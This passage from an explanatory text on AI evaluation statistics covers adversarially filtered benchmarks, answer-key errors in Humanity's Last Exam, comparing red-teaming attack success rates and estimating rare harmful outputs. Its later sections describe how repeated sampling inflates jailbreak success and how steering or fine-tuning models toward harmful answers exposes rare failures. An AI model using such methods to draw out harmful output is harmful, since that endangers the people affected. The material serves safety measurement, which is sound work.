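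When the filter model itself is tested, *q* equals *p* and the covariance is the variance between items, here 0.2² = 0.04. Its score is therefore 0.70 − 0.04/0.30, or 57%, as before. Suppose a second model is also 70% accurate on the pool, but its accuracy on each item is unrelated to the filter model's, so the covariance is zero. It scores 70% on the kept items and appears 13 points better than the filter model, although the two are equally accurate on the pool. A model similar to the filter model, such as a version with slightly different training, tends to fail the same items and scores near 57%.

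The effect was even stronger in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. Paid writers received a text and a target label and tried to write a statement that a model would label incorrectly. They saw the model's answer after each attempt. Other people then checked the statements that fooled the model, and the test sets contain only errors that they confirmed. A model called BERT was the target in round 1, and versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa, were the targets in rounds 2 and 3. The table gives the accuracy in percent of both models when trained on the same two ordinary datasets:

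| Model | MNLI (ordinary items) | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT scores zero on round 1 by design, because that round consists of examples it got wrong. In rounds 2 and 3, the weaker model scores higher. Random guessing would score 33%, so neither model's score in those rounds is much evidence of its general ability.

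The score also differs greatly from the rate at which people fooled the model. In round 3, confirmed errors made up 8.6% of the statements that people wrote. The type of RoBERTa model they wrote against scored only 20.4% on the test set, which left out every statement it had answered correctly. It scored above zero because the researchers had trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt.

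In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested automatic filtering on a larger scale, with 18 models and four datasets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the items and removed the items that the classifiers usually got right. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being tested, all but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

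Even when the researchers ignored such pairs, the ranking changed with the choice of filter. Part of this change is probably noise, because a few items can change the order of models that all score close to chance. The filters also kept more items on which human annotators disagreed, particularly when the filter model was strong. Some of these items may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled.

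Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. As the covariance formula shows, a developer can top such a test by building a model that makes different errors rather than fewer. Filtering also removes inputs that test skills the filter model has already mastered. If the bank's old chatbot always converted currencies correctly, a test built from its failures would contain no simple conversions, and a new chatbot that got them wrong would lose no points.

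One response is to filter items with several different models. Dynabench (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) is a website where people try to write items that a current model gets wrong but another person gets right. It added a fourth round to *Adversarial NLI*, using two models with different architectures so that the items would not fit the weaknesses of only one. This spreads the disadvantage over more models, but a new model that makes different errors would still have an advantage over them. Phang and colleagues expect that combining filters could reduce the unfairness but would still select items with disputed labels.

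*Humanity's First Exam* may have a mild version of the same problem. Its filter used models available in May and June 2026. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models have made significant progress on it over the last six months. Some of that progress is probably real, but the filter slightly favors models released later.

### Wrong answer keys and Humanity's Last Exam

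Filtering by failure also collects items with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such an item correctly is marked as failing it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys. A model that gets 70% of the other 980 right fails 294 of them, so the 20 bad items make up 6% of its failures. A model that gets 95% right fails 49 of the 980, and the bad items make up 29%. People therefore have to check the remaining items more carefully when the filter model is better.

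Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) combines expert writing with filtering. Specialists in many fields submitted very difficult questions, and the organizers screened them against the leading models of the time. Several reviews have since found many errors:

- The research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong, an estimate that *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) itself now cites.
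- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them. The reviewers had selected text questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the 16% doesn't apply to all of HLE.
- *HLE-Verified* (2026) presents a checked and revised version. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on it on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been faulty.

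Filtering may not have caused these errors, since very hard questions are also difficult for people to check. But because of the errors, the original HLE understates what models can do, and a score is hard to interpret unless readers know which version of the test it came from. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original HLE as a legacy test, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

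### Distance from ordinary use

Test inputs found by searching for failures can also differ from ordinary inputs in wording and subject. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec, a security company.

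Kaur measured similarity in two ways, one based on words and phrases and the other on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

| Comparison | Words and phrases | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark requests with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark requests with real chats | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark requests were thus more than three times as similar to each other as to the chats. This isn't surprising, because cooking questions would probably also resemble each other more than they resembled chats on every subject. Still, it is evidence against assuming that the failure rate on these benchmarks matches the rate in ordinary use.

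Kaur cautions that the comparison doesn't measure how far a benchmark is from real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly shows ordinary use, so a benchmark of harmful requests could be far from it and still close to what attackers write, as its designers intend. Measuring the distance from real attacks would require a large public collection of them, which Kaur believes doesn't exist. Kaur considers it more urgent to build one than to enlarge the existing benchmarks.

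The way people search for hard inputs affects how natural those inputs are. For a test of classifying text as positive, negative or neutral, Kiela and colleagues asked some writers to invent sentences that would fool a model and others to edit a sentence from a real review. The edited sentences were more varied. The bank's testers could similarly edit real messages instead of inventing requests that no customer or thief would send.

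### When attack success rates can be compared

In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. Evaluators often report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or goals for which they succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when such rates support a claim that one system is safer than another. They give two conditions that are together sufficient:

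- *Conceptual coherence*: the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- *Measurement validity*: each rate accurately measures its quantity.

To check the first condition, evaluators need to state what counts as success, which population of harmful goals they mean, and what the attacker knows and can do. They also need to state how they combine several attempts at the same goal. If one attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is:

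$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose testers ask the bank's chatbot for another customer's details and succeed 5% of the time. If they make 20 attempts at each goal and count the goal as reached if any attempt succeeds, the rate is 64%. Two teams might therefore report 5% and 64% for the same chatbot.

A published comparison of attack methods on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. These rates aren't comparable, because the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time.

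Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests 50 times each to a smaller Llama 2 model, without any special attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study, which made about 50 attempts per request, had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their rates aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent effectiveness of some attacks came from repetition.

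Two rates can also estimate comparable quantities and still be wrong, because some requests labeled harmful may be harmless. One widely cited set of 160 requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it helpfully counts as unsafe. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

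Judges can make different errors on different systems. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is:

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from the paper, attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on one system, but 90% and 30% on the other. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its error rates separately for each system and attack method. Another research team had found a real case in which judges often misread a particular safe behavior of the Claude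 2.1 model as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

The chatbots also have to be attacked under the same conditions. If the bank's testers develop their attacks on chatbot A and then reuse them on chatbot B, A will probably look worse, as a filter model does, because the attacks were selected for making it fail.

### Past failures as test items

When the bank collects real messages that its chatbot answered wrongly, it gets a *regression test*, which checks whether old failures come back. The selection effect applies here too. A message that the chatbot misread once in March might be one that it gets right nine times out of ten. If an updated version passes it in April, the old version probably would have as well. The bank can find out whether the update helped by running both versions several times on the collected messages. If the old version passes 57% on the new runs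 and the updated one 70%, the update gained 13 points on these messages, not the 70 it would appear to gain if the old version's score were counted as zero. The gain on other messages may be smaller, because the update may have been made to fix the collected ones.

The collection also depends on which failures people notice and report. Customers complain about a wrong answer that costs them money, but seldom about one they never discover. *Humanity's First Exam* has a similar bias by design. Kelly and colleagues used widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models to decide which skills to test. They then wrote new questions and required that a failure on each one look absurd. Dull mistakes therefore had little chance of being included, even if they are more common.

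Past failures can also be less useful for forecasting than ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, forecasts from past failures got the direction of 54% of large changes right, compared with 92% for forecasts from replayed conversations.

### What adversarial inputs are good for

A single confirmed failure shows that the failure is possible. If the bank claims that its chatbot never reveals another customer's balance, one tester who gets it to do so refutes the claim, even if no customer would have written the same message. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming, which doesn't require a success rate, and note that red teaming can also uncover kinds of failure nobody had thought to look for.

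Adversarial inputs also test the worst case, which matters when somebody is trying to cause it. If one wording in a million makes a bank's chatbot reveal account details, the average customer is unlikely to type it, but a thief can search for it and, after finding it, use it repeatedly. Kiela and colleagues make this argument for critical systems, where they consider the average case much less interesting than the worst one.

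Hard items can also distinguish models when ordinary items no longer do. Suppose 5% of the bank's messages involve several disputed charges, and two chatbots answer all the others correctly. One gets 60% of the hard messages right and the other gets 80%, so their overall accuracies are 98% and 99%. On 500 random messages, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for the difference, so a 1-point lead would not quite be statistically significant. If all 500 messages are hard, the lead is 20 points with a standard error of about 2. The bank can multiply both figures by 0.05 to estimate the overall lead as 1 point with a standard error of 0.1.

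That conversion works because the bank defined the hard messages by their content, knows their share of traffic and drew the 500 at random from them. It would not work for a set of messages that one of the chatbots had failed.

Another option is to use easy items but score them more strictly. The top five models on *Humanity's First Exam* differ by only about 2 points when each question is tried once. When they have to succeed consistently on repeated runs and closely related questions, their scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

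To compare systems fairly by their failures, evaluators can search for failures in each system separately. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid items that fool each system, alongside regular tests on ordinary items. Every system would need the same searchers, time and number of attempts. Nie and colleagues recorded one such measure, the number of attempts writers made for each text. The average rose from 3.4 in round 1 to 6.4 in round 2, when the target was a stronger model. But they had also raised the limit from five attempts to ten, so the increase doesn't show how much harder the new model was to fool.

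## Finding or ruling out rare failures

Suppose a bank runs its chatbot on 10,000 randomly chosen customer messages, and the chatbot never reveals another customer's account details. The failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 1 in 10,000, a test of this size would find no failures 37% of the time. But the bank can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be after a test with no failures.

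### The zero-failure bound

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be 0.03%. If customers send a million messages a day, 300 of them would fail.

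Kaur applies this bound to AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57% on such requests. If its true rate were 0.1%, it would have a 59% chance of refusing every request in the set. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 requests.

The upper limit is too low if the inputs aren't independent. Suppose the bank's 10,000 inputs are 400 requests, each in 25 wordings. If all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the test has only 400 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the inputs are equivalent to about 2,900 independent trials and the upper limit is 0.10%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.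 An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because all the scores are the same, and has to take it from an earlier test that produced some.

Sampling several answers to each prompt raises the same problem. The model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reports a harmful response on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

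### Weighing a clean test against one failure

An upper limit doesn't say how much a clean test should change anyone's mind. To calculate that, Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the failure rate is at an elevated level *p*, and that it is only half as high. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the lower one. Multiplying the earlier odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean test, the ratio is:

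$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n\approx e^{-np/2}$$

If the elevated rate is 1%, seeing 138 clean prompts halves the odds in its favor. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would then give the elevated one a probability of one third. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by only 0.77, which reduces the probability from 50% to 44%. Halving the odds would take 1,386 clean prompts at 0.1% and about 139,000 at 0.001%.

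The probability of exactly one failure is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the likelihood ratio for that result is:

$$\Lambda_1=2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}$$

The 2 is there because the failure is twice as likely under the elevated rate. The rest is the evidence from the other *n* − 1 prompts, which were clean. With 520 prompts, the two results change the odds of the elevated rate as follows:

| Elevated rate | Clean test multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
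|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

An elevated rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, and the lower rate between two and three, so a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. One failure favors the elevated rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%. It is stronger evidence for the elevated rate than a test with no failures is against it only if the elevated rate is below about 0.13%, or 0.69/*n* for a test of *n* prompts.

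These results assume independent prompts and a grader that makes no mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm, so the bank should check any failure by hand. The results also depend on which failure rates are compared. If a rate of 0.1% were compared with a rate a hundred times lower, instead of one half as high, one failure would multiply the odds in favor of the 0.1% rate by about 60.

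Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. In an invented example from Kaur, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. They would fall about as much if the model passed 4,400 prompts, assuming an elevated failure rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. To estimate the 90% success rate, testers have to try the campaign on models known to have the problem. A campaign in which each attempt builds on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses.

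### Testing risky inputs more often

If evaluators know which inputs are risky, they can test more of them and correct for the oversampling afterward. Suppose 1% of the bank's messages mention another person's account, and the chatbot fails on 1 in 100 of these and 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The overall failure rate is about 0.011%.

With 10,000 messages drawn uniformly from the traffic, the bank would see 1.1 failures on average. The standard error is 0.0105 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. Now suppose the bank draws 5,000 messages from each stratum and weights the two failure rates by their shares of traffic, which is a case of Horvitz-Thompson weighting. The standard error becomes:

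$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.99^2\times 0.00001}{5{,}000}+\frac{0.01^2\times 0.0099}{5{,}000}}\approx 0.0046\text{ percentage points}$$

A uniform sample would need about 51,000 messages to match this.

The ordinary messages account for 91% of the remaining variance. They rarely cause a failure, but each failure among them moves the estimate 99 times as far as a failure among the risky messages. Drawing more risky messages would therefore hardly help. The best split is about 7,600 ordinary messages and 2,400 risky ones, which lowers the standard error to 0.0041 points.

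The bank would probably not notice how uncertain its estimate is. There is a 95% chance that the 5,000 ordinary messages contain no failures, in which case the usual formula treats their contribution to the error as zero and gives a standard error of only about 0.0014 points. The zero-failure bound for the ordinary messages is 0.06%, more than five times the true overall rate. Oversampling thus improves the estimate on average but makes it harder to rule out failures among ordinary messages.

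The method also depends on recognizing risky inputs in advance. Suppose the bank's filter catches only half of the risky messages and leaves the rest in the ordinary stratum. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but its standard error rises to 0.0109 points, slightly higher than the uniform sample's. If the bank tested only the messages its filter caught and assumed the others were safe, it would estimate a rate of 0.005%, less than half the true rate.

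### Estimating very small probabilities

Some failures are too rare for any affordable random sample, such as a one-in-ten-million event that OpenAI's deployment simulation would also miss. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare ways to estimate such probabilities. One is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution *q* that makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change:

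$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathrm{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right]$$

Here *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of input *x* under the original and altered distributions, and the last factor is 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under *q* as under *p* gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Wu and Hilton used a very simple rare event, a small language model outputting a particular token next, so that they could check estimates against known answers. They tested three models on eight types of random input, such as strings of Python tokens. For each combination, they ran the model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 output tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls.

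The importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) can estimate the token's probability without finding such an input. It records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 activations, this gives over 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

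Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a case for methods like QLD, because a search for an input that produces a rare output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model returned a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen hash, but they could estimate the probability of that hash by treating hashes as random.

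*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that the original comparison first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. A real evaluator wouldn't have these. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if one activation in ten passes the first of seven thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing all seven is 1 in 10 million.

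The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error counted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the stepwise method was the most accurate on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate. Both studies used tiny models and single-token outputs. A harmful plan or a long piece of faulty code is much harder to define and search for.

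### Sampling from a less safe model

More recent methods estimate how often a model's full answers to a fixed request are harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

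To estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples, they create a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activations toward harmful answers. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

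Rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the Phi-4 model, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Ten thousand ordinary samples are enough to detect the higher rate but far too few to confirm the lower one. A rate measured for one wording is therefore a poor estimate of the risk when users phrase the same request differently.

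Importance sampling can also give estimates that are much too low. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, but its less safe version nearly always fails in the first way. A sample of practical size will probably contain no failures of the second kind, and weighting can't correct for failures that never appear. If one does appear, its weight may be so large that it dominates the estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem *under-coverage*. They train a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of the estimates for a small GPT-2 model were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Each estimate took 128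 samples after training. The larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how much under-coverage can matter. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write more secure code. One failure they looked for was comparing secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can give away information about the secret. Their method works in three steps:

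1. Compare the probabilities that two versions of the model, from before and after safety training, give to each token. Then push these probabilities in the opposite direction to the training until failures become common.
2. Choose how far to push by measuring how much the output distribution changes, without grading any answers. The aim is a point where the logarithm of the failure rate is still changing at a steady pace.
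3. Grade 1,024 answers at that point. Use the token probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate is changing, and extend this line back to the original models.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. In one programming task, the direct rate was 12 in 100,000. The line's estimate was 1.3 times too high, while importance sampling on the same 1,024 answers gave one about 77 times too low. None of the programs that failed in the direct sample had appeared among the failures in the 1,024 answers.

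When the 1,024 answers included nearly all the failure types, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and the line's estimate was once five times too high. An evaluator can't tell which situation applies without the large direct sample, though a large gap between the two estimates is a warning. The evidence comes from a single model and short pieces of code, and the method requires access to the token probabilities of both versions.

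### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Developers also want to know what will happen when a model receives far more requests than they can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. Even if no test request causes a failure, some are more likely to cause one than others, and the highest probabilities tend to rise predictably with the number of requests.

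They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score is close to a straight line among the highest scores. If a share of 1/*n* scores above ψ, then:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b$$

The evaluator fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to a larger *n*.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests. The forecast probabilities are then 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest of a million.

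Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was about 50-fold. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

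Harm can also come from many requests that each carry little risk. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. When they started from 1,000 requests, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Because the line depends on only ten requests, a different test set can give quite a different forecast. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which won't hold if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it in new ways. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, so the evidence doesn't show whether the line stays straight for the billions of requests that a popular model receives.

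Most of these tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because this takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. From 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the chance that the worst of the remaining requests would exceed a given level of risk. This was an easier test, because the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both groups, and the second group was only about twice as large as the first.
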